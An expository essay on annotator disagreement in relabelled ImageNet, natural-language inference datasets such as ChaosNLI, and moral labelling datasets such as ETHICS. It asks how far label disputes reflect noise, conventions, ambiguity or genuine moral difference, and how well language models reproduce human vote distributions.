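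Part of the gap comes from how each team handled doubt. Beyer and colleagues left 6% of the photographs without a label because none of the suggested labels had enough support, and Guo counts the original label as wrong for all of these. ReImageNet's annotators could mark an object as "not sure", and Guo leaves those photographs out. A photograph that annotators on both teams were unsure about could therefore count as an error under Beyer's labels but be excluded under ReImageNet's.

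### What the disputes are about

Some original labels are plainly wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat, contains many photographs of tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran a recognition program over the training photographs in that class, and it classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers. These mistakes are systematic, probably because searches for "tiger cat" also return tigers. But hardly anyone who saw one of these tiger photographs beside the definition would defend the label.

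Annotators who choose different labels for a photograph of several objects often agree about what it shows. Suppose ten annotators must each choose one label for a picture of a cluttered desk, and four choose "mouse", three "keyboard" and three "desk". Raw agreement is 12/45, or 0.27, which is lower than for a six-to-four split over a blurry cat. But if someone asked each of them separately whether the picture showed a mouse, whether it showed a keyboard and whether it showed a desk, all ten would say yes to all three questions, and raw agreement would be 1.

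In ReImageNet, photographs with several valid labels are much more common than photographs with a wrong label. Of the 16,666 with several valid labels, 15,279 have the original label among them. Counting these cases as disagreement makes the total too high, and the same problem arises with moral labels. An act can be both generous and dishonest, and an annotator who can pick only one of the two words has not rejected the other by doing so.

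Overlapping classes cause a similar problem in images of a single object. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, though people now use the words interchangeably. Kisel and colleagues found that a program which matches pictures to words put 36% of the laptops under "laptop" and 45% under "notebook". There are also classes for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". In WordNet, a sunglass is a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but the makers of ImageNet filled both classes with sunglasses. Some classes fall within others, since every bathtub is also a tub. When two annotators choose different labels in these cases, they agree about the object, and the difference comes from the list of classes.

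Disagreements about conventions are harder to resolve. ReImageNet's annotators kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. A sharper photograph would not help, because everybody can already see that the gun is a toy. Vasudevan and colleagues take the title of their paper from a similar case, a photograph of unbaked bagels labelled "dough". A program had answered "bagel", and the researchers thought this should not count as a mistake. Knowing more about the dough would not settle when it becomes a bagel.

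People also differ in how hard they look. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every object they could find. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, that included a minivan and a car wheel only a few dozen pixels across, which annotators could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so the labels depended on each annotator's patience. The group then asked them to label only what stands out when a person first looks at the picture, which it describes elsewhere as at least what someone notices within five seconds. This makes the task more manageable, but people still notice different things, and the group lists this among the remaining differences between its annotators.

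Some disputes over labels need an expert to settle them. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", and ReImageNet's annotators changed it to "sidewinder", a different snake that looks almost identical to non-specialists. The group confirmed the change by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, where sidewinders live but Saharan horned vipers do not. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check four classes from the weasel family. The label was right for 68% of the images labelled "mink", 44% of those labelled "weasel", 32% of those labelled "polecat" and 2% of those labelled "black-footed ferret". Most of the images in that last class showed domestic ferrets.

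They add that ordinary annotators tend to make the same mistakes about such animals, so a majority vote cannot reveal them. In these cases, the disagreement between the crowd and the expert matters far more than disagreement within the crowd. Even the expert could not decide on 30% of the photographs in the mink class, because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden. These photographs resemble the blurry deer in CIFAR-10H.

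Better information would settle the labels for the bridge and the snakes, and a better list of classes, or permission to give several labels, would settle those for the laptops and the cluttered desk. But two people could know everything about the photographs of the toy gun, the dough and the tiny minivan and still label them differently. This matters to the comparison argument because it shows that disputes with no hidden fact to discover also occur outside morality. Nobody has counted how many of the 14% of photographs on which the two relabellings differ are disputes of this kind. The share may be small, since much of the gap comes from method and from doubt.

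### Settling conventions by rewriting the definitions

Volkov and colleagues kept changing their labelling rules as the work went on. They had already studied ImageNet's problems and expected to write reliable instructions before labelling began. But nearly every question in the annotators' group chat turned up a case that the rules did not cover, as did tests in which several annotators labelled the same photographs without being told it was a test.

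Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its photographs and wrote a working definition in a shared table. The researchers and annotators discussed difficult classes until they had an answer. They based the definitions on the photographs in each class, and preferred renaming a class to discarding photographs. For example, WordNet's definition of the class "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to spikes of grain, but most of the photographs show maize.

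Redefining a class changes which labels count as errors. All 50 validation photographs in the class "canoe" show kayaks, so by a strict dictionary definition all 50 labels are wrong. When Kisel and colleagues renamed the class "kayak" for a program that matches pictures to words, the program's accuracy on the class rose from 48% to 100%. The new name also made all 50 labels correct. An estimate such as ReImageNet's 12% therefore depends on the definitions used. Volkov and colleagues suggest that their stricter definitions may have removed some labels that earlier teams accepted.

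For recurring disputes, the group made general rules:

- When one class contains another, annotators give the most specific label, and the broader one follows automatically.
- When one object is part of another, as a space bar is part of a keyboard, they label both.
- When two classes mean the same thing, either label will do.
- When an object is a toy, a drawing or a sculpture, it gets the label of the thing it imitates, plus a mark for "rendition".

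The last rule works rather well for the toy gun. It counts as a gun, but anyone who thinks it shouldn't can use the mark to leave it out. The rule settles which label to record while keeping the information the two sides were arguing over. Reflections have a similar mark.

Philosophers call this stipulation, which means deciding what a word will cover instead of discovering it. It worked here because the annotators had no stake in the answer. Someone who thinks toy guns are not guns can still label them as guns without feeling that anything is wrong, since the rule only has to be clear and useful for grading programs.

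A similar rule could be written for moral labels, for example that secretly reading another person's letters is always "wrong". Annotators who followed it would give the same label to a daughter who secretly reads her father's letters to check for signs of a swindle. But those who think she acted well would probably say the rule was mistaken, and their agreement would show only that they had followed instructions. High agreement on a moral dataset with detailed instructions is therefore weaker evidence of shared judgment than it seems.

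The same caution applies to ReImageNet. Its annotators shared one table of definitions, so a bad definition would affect every photograph in the class, and comparing the annotators' labels would not reveal the error. They also shared a background, coming from the Czech Republic, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. Volkov and colleagues name the abaya, a robe that many Muslim women wear, as something outside the annotators' experience. The annotators read about such things online, but seven people who learn what an abaya is from the same few websites may all make the same mistake.

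A group whose members all use a word the same way may not notice that people elsewhere use it differently. In American English, "weasel" can mean the whole weasel family, including minks and polecats, while British speakers usually mean a few small species. An American who calls a mink a weasel is not mistaken about the animal. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own panel of five, whose judgments they describe as reflecting "a biased worldview". They tried to limit this by using the validation photographs to set the boundaries of each class, even where these did not match their own idea of it. This replaced the panel's worldview with that of the people who first collected the photographs, which is reflected, for example, in their giving the iPod its own class.

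## Disagreement about what a sentence implies

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. An annotator assumes that the first sentence, the premise, is true and picks "entailment" if the second, the hypothesis, is also true, "contradiction" if it is false, or "neutral" if the premise does not settle the question. Researchers have long used the task to test how well programs understand language.

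The premise "Three dogs on a sidewalk" clearly entails that there is more than one dog. A harder pair is a premise about a person at sunrise "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and the hypothesis "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) showed this pair to 100 annotators, and 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. The annotators could not have looked up the answer, since the question is only what the premise supports. Presumably half assumed that a person under an open parachute is on the way to a safe landing, and the other half noticed that the premise does not mention landing.

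### A strict reading or an ordinary one

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. The parachute pair is neutral by that definition, because the glider might be about to hit a power line. But the definition is hard to apply to ordinary text, because it assumes that every word has a fixed meaning. NLI datasets mostly use a looser definition, which Dagan and colleagues published in 2006. Under it, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given common background knowledge. Each annotator has to decide how probable a hypothesis must be to count as "most likely true".

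Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, recount an early argument about how to define the task of judging what a sentence implies. Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition that specified how much knowledge of the world annotators may use and separated what a sentence states from what it merely suggests. Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because programs ought to draw the inferences that people draw in practice. The field never formally settled the question, but the large datasets that followed used Manning's approach.

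NLI researchers could have settled the matter with a rule, as ReImageNet's annotators did for toy guns. For example, they could have told everyone to choose "neutral" unless the premise guarantees the hypothesis. Part of the disagreement in NLI data therefore exists because researchers chose to let people use their ordinary judgment. This makes a moral dataset with light instructions more comparable to NLI than to ReImageNet.

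### One opinion with noise, or two opinions

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether NLI disagreement is just noise around a single right answer. They drew 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, whose premises come from image captions, and MNLI, whose premises come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. For each pair, 50 people on Mechanical Turk moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false (−50) to definitely true (50). The middle (0) meant that the premise did not settle it. The annotators did not see the numbers.

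The researchers then removed 14 people whose ratings agreed unusually poorly with other people's, and 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Removing people for disagreeing with others may exclude real dissenters, so if anything it understates the disagreement. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, so that someone who made only small movements of the slider would not count as a dissenter.

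If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve around the right answer. The curve can be wide for a hard pair, but it should have one peak. The researchers tested this separately for each pair:

1. They set aside ten of the ratings at random.
2. They fitted a single bell curve to the rest, which numbered 29 on average.
3. They fitted a mixture to the same ratings. A mixture is a sum of several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. The fitting procedure chose how many curves to use and could choose just one.
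4. They calculated how probable each model made the ten ratings they had set aside.

They repeated this with ten random splits and averaged the results. Step 4 matters because a mixture can nearly always be made to match the ratings used to fit it.

To illustrate the test, suppose that half the annotators give rescaled ratings around +1 and half around −1, each group with a spread of 0.3. The best single bell curve has its centre at 0 and a spread of 1.04, so it is highest where there are almost no ratings. For a new rating of +1, the single curve gives a probability density of 0.24, and a mixture of two curves gives 0.66. An average would mislead in the same way. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) points out that if one annotator thinks a hypothesis very likely and another thinks it very unlikely, the mean is a medium likelihood that neither believes.

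One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the mixture gave more than a fifth of the weight to a second curve, and it rarely needed a third. When the mixture used extra curves, it almost always predicted the unseen ratings at least as well as the single curve, so the second peak was not an accident of who was in the sample. The answer for one pair with two peaks depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful, and the answer for another depended on whether a person who confesses that something happened must be telling the truth.

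The 20% figure is rough because it depends on the assumption that noise produces a bell curve. That is doubtful near the ends of a slider, where most people who are sure choose the limit and a few stop short. Two curves may then fit the lopsided ratings better than one, even if everyone holds the same opinion. Two peaks also don't show that each person would answer the same way a week later. Testing that would require asking the same people twice.

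### Giving annotators more context

A sharper photograph would have settled most of the disputes in CIFAR-10H. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether more context would do the same for disputes about what a sentence implies. They took premises from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise with a related word, such as an opposite or a broader term. Some annotators saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph around the premise.

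Annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The mixture's advantage over the single curve was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs, though the last two do not differ significantly. In one example, annotators who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. The researchers suggest that people share default meanings for single words, while a longer text leaves them more room to guess what the writer had in mind.

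They call the study exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to read. Tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than gather them around two points, so it explains the variance better than it explains the second peak. A more serious limit is that the paragraphs were just the text surrounding the sentences and were not chosen to answer the disputed question. A sentence saying that the glider landed unhurt would surely have settled the disagreement over the parachute pair.

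Still, ordinary context did not reduce disagreement about boating, which complicates one way of telling moral disagreement from factual disagreement. If a fuller story about the daughter who reads her father's letters left annotators as divided as before, that alone might not show that their dispute was about something other than facts.

### A hundred labels per pair

Nie and colleagues kept the usual three labels but collected 100 new annotations for each of the 4,645 items in their dataset, ChaosNLI. They took some of the items from the standard test collections of SNLI and MNLI, which hold about 10,000 pairs each. From these they used only the pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label, about 15% of the SNLI pairs and 16% of the MNLI pairs. They also relabelled all 1,532 items of a third collection, αNLI, in which annotators see the beginning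 and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains how one led to the other.

A majority vote would have removed real disagreement along with careless answers, so the researchers screened the annotators instead. Before starting, people had to answer five easy items correctly, and about 40% of those who tried the SNLI and MNLI version failed. The researchers also included easy items throughout the work, on which over 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked people who missed too many. Even practised annotators gave the expected answer to only about 92% of these items, so slips affect perhaps one answer in twelve, far too few to produce a 50-50 split.

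The new majority often differed from the old label:

| Collection | Items relabelled | Majority changed | Changed items as a share of the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The last column gives minimums for SNLI and MNLI because the researchers did not relabel pairs on which the original annotators had agreed more. High rates are expected with so few original votes. If 60% of people would choose entailment and the rest neutral, most of a group of five will still choose neutral 32% of the time.

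Small samples don't explain every change. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. If only 7% of people would choose entailment, three out of five would do so about three times in a thousand. The researchers may have picked out a rare accident as a striking example. Or the two groups may have applied different standards, since the new instructions reserved entailment for statements that are "definitely correct" and the researchers corrected people's mistakes on the easy items. If so, the instructions brought annotators close to agreement on this pair but left them evenly divided on the parachute pair.

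The researchers also asked a separate group of 100 people to label 200 items from each collection. The second group's majority label matched the first group's on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Even with 100 voters, then, repeating the vote on disputed MNLI pairs would change the majority label about one time in seven.

### Why annotators chose different labels

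Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, read through 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. Five of these concern the meaning of the sentences, three concern gaps in the instructions, and two concern the habits of annotators. Here are seven of them, with the sentences shortened:

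| Cause | Premise | Hypothesis | Votes for entailment, neutral, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a word | Technological advances come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 82, 17, 1 |
| Something taken for granted | What changed? | Nothing changed | 4, 76, 20 |
| Likely but not certain | Someone calls a thing absurd, and Sir James nods | Sir James thinks it is absurd | 63, 35, 2 |
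| Who the sentence is about | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, the Mughal Prime Minister | Jahangir was Mughal Prime Minister | 24, 45, 31 |
| Questions, which are neither true nor false | Where is art? | What is the place of virtue? | 1, 59, 40 |
| A small addition | 58% of a company's beds are empty | 58% of its beds are empty, said the report | 97, 3, 0 |
| Shared wording | It sounds convincing when the townsfolk say it | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 68, 27, 5 |

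The other three are hints that a writer could take back, typing errors or fragments, and uncertainty about the time a hypothesis refers to. The most common cause, found in 165 of the 450 pairs, was a conclusion that is likely but not certain. The meaning of a word was a cause in 124 pairs, and some pairs had more than one cause.

People sometimes disagreed little even when a pair had a possible cause of disagreement. In the first row of the table, 82 people out of 100 treated advances in technology as including electronics. Jiang and de Marneffe found no cause for 11 of the pairs, and on these an average of 84 people chose the majority label. They inferred the causes by reading the sentences, without asking the people who had labeled them. Two trained linguists who sorted the same pairs by cause agreed fairly well but far from perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69.

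They point out that a split vote, like the clicks on "cat" and "dog" in CIFAR-10H, can arise in two ways. One is uncertainty about the world. The 63 votes for Sir James may reflect a judgment most annotators share, that a man who nods probably agrees but might not. The other is uncertainty about what the sentence means. The votes on Jahangir may reflect two different readings, since "Prime Minister" could mean one man or two who held the office at different times.

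### How much of it is ambiguity

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that researchers should treat much of the disagreement in NLI as a sign of ambiguous text. "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but both can be true if Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from a distance. The paper proposes first detecting whether a sentence pair is ambiguous, then identifying the type of ambiguity, writing out a clear version for each reading, and labeling each version separately. It focuses on ambiguity because that source of disagreement is in the text itself. Disagreement can also come from vague instructions, which researchers can fix, and from annotators' habits, some of which are mistakes.

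This is a position paper, and its authors acknowledge that they have not tested the proposal. No dataset marks which pairs are ambiguous or how, and no established method separates ambiguity from the other causes of disagreement.

Their idea of ambiguity is also very broad. In one of their examples, the premise is that an organisation hopes to take on 25 or 35 more people when its new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. The premise does not seem to have a second meaning. Readers seem to disagree about how much to guess from it, and rewriting it in clearer versions would not help unless somebody also decided how likely a conclusion must be to count as entailment. The 2006 definition left that threshold open, and Jiang and de Marneffe's most common category consists of cases like this one.

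Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's annotators used a slider, so they did not have to choose a cut-off between labels. Two annotators who both think a hypothesis 70% likely may choose different labels, but they should put the slider in about the same place. The pairs that needed only one curve are consistent with people choosing different labels because their cut-offs differ. On the remaining fifth of pairs, people seem to have disagreed about how likely the hypothesis was, perhaps because they read the sentences differently.

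When ambiguity causes a split, the two sides may not disagree about anything. Someone who takes "likes" to mean friendship can agree that the other label would be right for distant admiration. Some splits over moral labels may be similar. An annotator who calls the daughter's conduct "acceptable" may mean that it is forgivable, and one who calls it "wrong" may agree that it is forgivable. But if both mean the same thing by these words, clearer wording will not resolve the dispute.

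### Labels that annotators took back

Some labels are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to find these by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators, three of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per pair and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

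The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation for it. By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. In one pair, the premise says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. The annotator later rejected this reason, although two of the other three annotators thought it made sense.

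Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels that were later rejected by the annotators who had given them, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of this rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels makes the rest more alike. The sentence pairs had an average of 1.76 different labels at first, and 1.50 after annotators withdrew their own errors. Most of the variety therefore remained, though earlier annotators had already disagreed about these pairs.

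By the second round, the annotators had seen everyone else's reasons, so some may have withdrawn a label because they changed their minds rather than because it was a slip. Telling slips from changes of mind would require asking people again without showing them anything new.

Having few votes was a poor sign that a label was wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 rarest, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. At least one person still defended each of the other 65 after a month or more. On disputed pairs like these, a majority vote discards more defended minority readings than errors.

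### How well programs reproduce the split

Programs do well on NLI items that people agree on. Nie and colleagues tested nine language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on existing datasets that give each item a single label. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items that people agreed on most, as measured by entropy, to about 50% on those they agreed on least. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the majority on a closely divided item might change with a new group of annotators. But the finding limits the premise that machines learn well from people who disagree, because the models did little better than guess the majority label on the disputed items.

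The models' confidence did not reflect human disagreement either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT on each of their five datasets and compared its probabilities with the annotators' ratings, which they had sorted into labels. For a fair comparison, they used only the 289 pairs on which BERT had predicted the majority label. The cross-entropy between its probabilities and the human answers was 0.37, but it would have been 0.03 if people had answered in line with those probabilities. The model's confidence depended mostly on which dataset it had trained on. After training on SNLI, it typically put nearly all its probability on one label, while after training on a set of news sentences, it divided its probability among labels for nearly every pair.

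Nie and colleagues measured the same mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions *p* and *q* with their average *m*:

JSD = √(½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*))

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical. A second group of 100 people provides a standard for how close a program could get.

| Distance from the first 100 people's votes | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
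|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Closest of the nine models | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| A second group of 100 people | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On MNLI, every model did slightly worse than a program that always gave the three labels equal probability.

Much of this gap comes from overconfidence, which is fairly easy to correct. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) measured the distance between ChaosNLI's votes and the probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The distance was 0.371 for the unadjusted model. Dividing the model's scores by a single number, chosen to best fit the human votes, made it less confident and reduced the distance to 0.220. A more elaborate method, which learns to alter the model's internal activity for each item, reduced it to 0.198. That is still some way above the 0.06 or 0.07 that a second group of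 people achieved in Nie and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different selections of items, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In nearly every case, the reasoning brought the models' probabilities somewhat closer to the human votes. They then gave each model reasoning written by another model. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the choice of model accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from the human votes. The reasoning thus largely determined which label a model ranked first, but had little effect on how the model divided its probability among the labels.

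Another way to try to recreate the spread of human opinion is to ask many different models. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 models to label 1,000 items from each ChaosNLI collection and compared the models' votes with the human ones. They expressed the result as the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would estimate the human split equally well. On MNLI, one random person's label has an average squared error of about 0.45, and the error for *k* people is that figure divided by *k*. The panel's error was 0.197, so the 32 models were as accurate as about 2.3 people. The equivalent figures were 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for αNLI. Because the models tend to make the same errors, Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

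However, each model gave only its best label. If all 32 had correctly identified the majority view on a pair that divides people 60 to 40, they would have looked unanimous. The study therefore shows that polling models is a poor substitute for polling people, but it did not test whether a model could estimate the split if asked directly.

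## How much annotators disagree on moral labels

Researchers use the term "moral label" for at least three different tasks. One annotator might read about a daughter who reads her father's letters to check whether someone is swindling him, and name the moral themes, such as care for a parent or betrayal of his trust. Another might judge her conduct "acceptable" or "wrong". A third might be given her dilemma and have to choose between reading the letters and leaving a possible swindler alone.

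Only the verdict and the dilemma require the annotator's own moral judgment. Naming a theme is closer to NLI, because the annotator judges what a text expresses. Someone who thinks the daughter did nothing wrong can still see that a writer accuses her of betrayal. People may agree about the themes but disagree about the verdict, or vice versa.

### Naming the moral theme of a text

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) presents 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy and the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray. The labels come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. At least three people labelled each tweet, marking as many of the ten virtues and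 vices as they saw in it or marking it as non-moral.

The researchers repeatedly trained 13 undergraduates as annotators. Early on, the annotators discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. But the researchers thought that stressing agreement too much would hide real variation, so they also told the annotators not to let rules of thumb replace their own judgment. Ten of the 13 placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale, and a more mixed group might have disagreed more.

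Few tweets have any moral content, so instead of sampling at random, the researchers used a program to score how close each tweet's wording was to each theme. For every topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten themes and another 500 with scores near zero. This method favored tweets that were likely to contain moral language, whether or not people would agree about it.

They report that kappa was relatively low for all the themes, but that agreement was reasonably high on an adjusted version of kappa. The adjusted version sets chance agreement at one half, however rare a label is, so with two options it equals 2*P*ₒ − 1. The two measures can differ enormously. About 2% of the tweets about All Lives Matter expressed degradation, compared with about 14% of those about Hurricane Sandy. Suppose that two annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a tweet expressed it:

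| Share of tweets each annotator marks | Marked by each, per 1,000 | Marked by both | Kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 14% | 140 | 125 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the annotators agree about nearly every tweet because almost none contain the theme of degradation. When one annotator does find it, the other usually doesn't. The adjusted figure therefore overstates agreement and doesn't show that people recognise the same moral themes.

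In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) give the votes for one tweet, whose writer reported that the police had beaten Freddie Gray, that he was unarmed and that he had died that day.

| Label | Annotators who chose it |
|---|---|
| Harm | 2 |
| Cheating | 2 |
| Betrayal | 2 |
| Non-moral | 2 |
| Authority | 1 |
| Subversion | 1 |

The entropy of these ten votes is 2.52 bits, out of a possible 3.46 for eleven labels. This figure overstates the disagreement, as it did for the cluttered desk in ImageNet, because the same person can see harm, cheating and betrayal in one event. But an annotator who chose "non-moral" could not also choose a theme, so the two who chose it disagreed with everyone else.

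So at least four people labelled the tweet, and no tweet about the Baltimore protests had more than five annotators. Hoover and colleagues count a theme as present if at least half the annotators chose it. By that rule, the tweet expresses harm, cheating and betrayal if it had four annotators, but none of them if it had five.

The two people who chose "non-moral" may have done so because the writer reported events without condemning anyone, not because they approved of the beating. In that case, the annotators disagreed about how much to read into a text, as annotators did over many NLI pairs. Mokhberian and colleagues explain the disagreement over another tweet differently. Its writer was delighted that six officers had been arrested, and they say the labels depend on whether an annotator supports the police. If they are right, annotators' own views can affect their labels even when the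 task is only to name a theme.

Álvarez and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, found that tweets with strong moral meaning were harder to annotate. This may be partly because annotators had only one label for non-moral tweets but ten themes to choose from for moral ones. Mokhberian and colleagues likewise found that annotators agreed unanimously on many non-moral tweets, but on few about purity or degradation.

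### Finding a moral argument or a hidden judgment

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of whether a passage uses a moral value to support a demand. A complaint that a mayor ignores child poverty, followed by a call to make politicians answer for it, counts as "moralising", while a neutral description of researchers studying child poverty does not. The team searched German texts, from parliamentary debates to Wikipedia discussions, for passages containing at least one of about 3,000 words that can signal morality. Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged each passage, with a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements.

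The team then gave 150 of these passages, with the same detailed instructions, to three experts who had worked on the project for more than a year and two student assistants who had worked on it for a few months. The experts marked an average of 38% of the passages as moralising, while the students marked 23% and 24%.

Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralising is narrower than their definition, so people find more moralising as they get used to the project. The experts agreed with each other more than the students did, but this does not show that the students missed something plainly there. Like the ReImageNet annotators with their shared table of definitions, the experts had learned to use a word in the same way. Even the experts' labels changed over time. After an earlier round of review, the team had classified 73 of the same 150 passages (49%) as moralising.

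All five annotators agreed on about three-fifths of the passages. The rest divided about equally between splits of four to one and three to two. These shares imply a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa just over 0.5. One passage that split four to one is a letter to a newspaper about a German procedure for convicting people in writing. The writer says that most defendants need an oral hearing, and that reading out the indictment has become an undignified ritual. Four annotators said that this was not moralising. The fifth had some reason to disagree, since "undignified" is a moral criticism and the writer wants something changed. As with toy guns in ImageNet, no further fact about the passage would settle the matter.

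Agreement was lower when readers had to work out what a writer thought of somebody's character. Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, took 6,820 sentences from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Two annotators decided whether each sentence implied a character trait in anyone it mentioned, a third broke ties, and the 2,018 sentences that did were kept. About five new readers then read each of these sentences with the post's title and said what traits the writer was implying and whether each was good or bad.

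The researchers chose these sentences because most of the first annotators saw a judgment in them. Yet all five new readers found one in only 291 sentences, or 14.4%. Unanimity is a strict standard, as it was for CIFAR-10H. If each reader had a 68% chance of noticing a judgment, all five would notice one about 14.4% of the time. So the typical reader saw a judgment in at most about two-thirds of the sentences.

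When readers did see a trait, they often disagreed about whether it was good or bad (alpha = 0.354). Most of the traits they found were vices, and this imbalance lowers alpha just as a rare label lowers kappa. If readers had called half the traits bad, this alpha would correspond to raw agreement of about 0.68. If they had called four-fifths bad, it would correspond to about 0.79, which still means two readers disagreeing about roughly one trait in five.

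One sentence criticised the African National Congress for using its large parliamentary majority to pursue Marxist policies instead of building the country. One reader thought the writer supported apartheid. Another thought the sentence meant that the country had given importance to social and economic policies. The two readers understood the claim differently, so they were not drawing different moral conclusions about the same claim. A few more sentences from the post might have settled what the writer meant.

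### Giving a verdict on an act

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) deliberately removed most of the disagreement from ETHICS, the largest dataset discussed here. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* introduced the dataset to test how well language models predict widely shared moral judgments. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, on justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something they did, and the label records whether they clearly should not have done it.

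Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to exclude ambiguous dilemmas, and they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote pairs of scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. Several other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers threw out scenarios with low agreement. All the annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

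Keeping only the scenarios that annotators agree on makes the remaining examples look more settled than they are. Suppose five people relabel each scenario and the researchers keep it only if all five agree. A scenario that 95% of people would call wrong survives 77% of the time, one that 70% would call wrong survives 17%, and one that divides people evenly survives 6%. Every surviving scenario has perfect agreement, including the few that would divide a larger group. The share of scenarios the researchers threw out would be a better measure of moral disagreement than any score for those they kept.

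The wording of the question also hides some disagreement. A person who thinks an act slightly wrong and a person who thinks it harmless can both say that it is not *clearly* wrong. The researchers also asked people to assume normal circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might break in to save someone. This design is sensible for a test of basic moral knowledge, but it means that high agreement on ETHICS results mostly from the design. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of how people and language models judge scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, warns that majority labels can hide minority views and treats disagreement as meaningful instead of as simple error.

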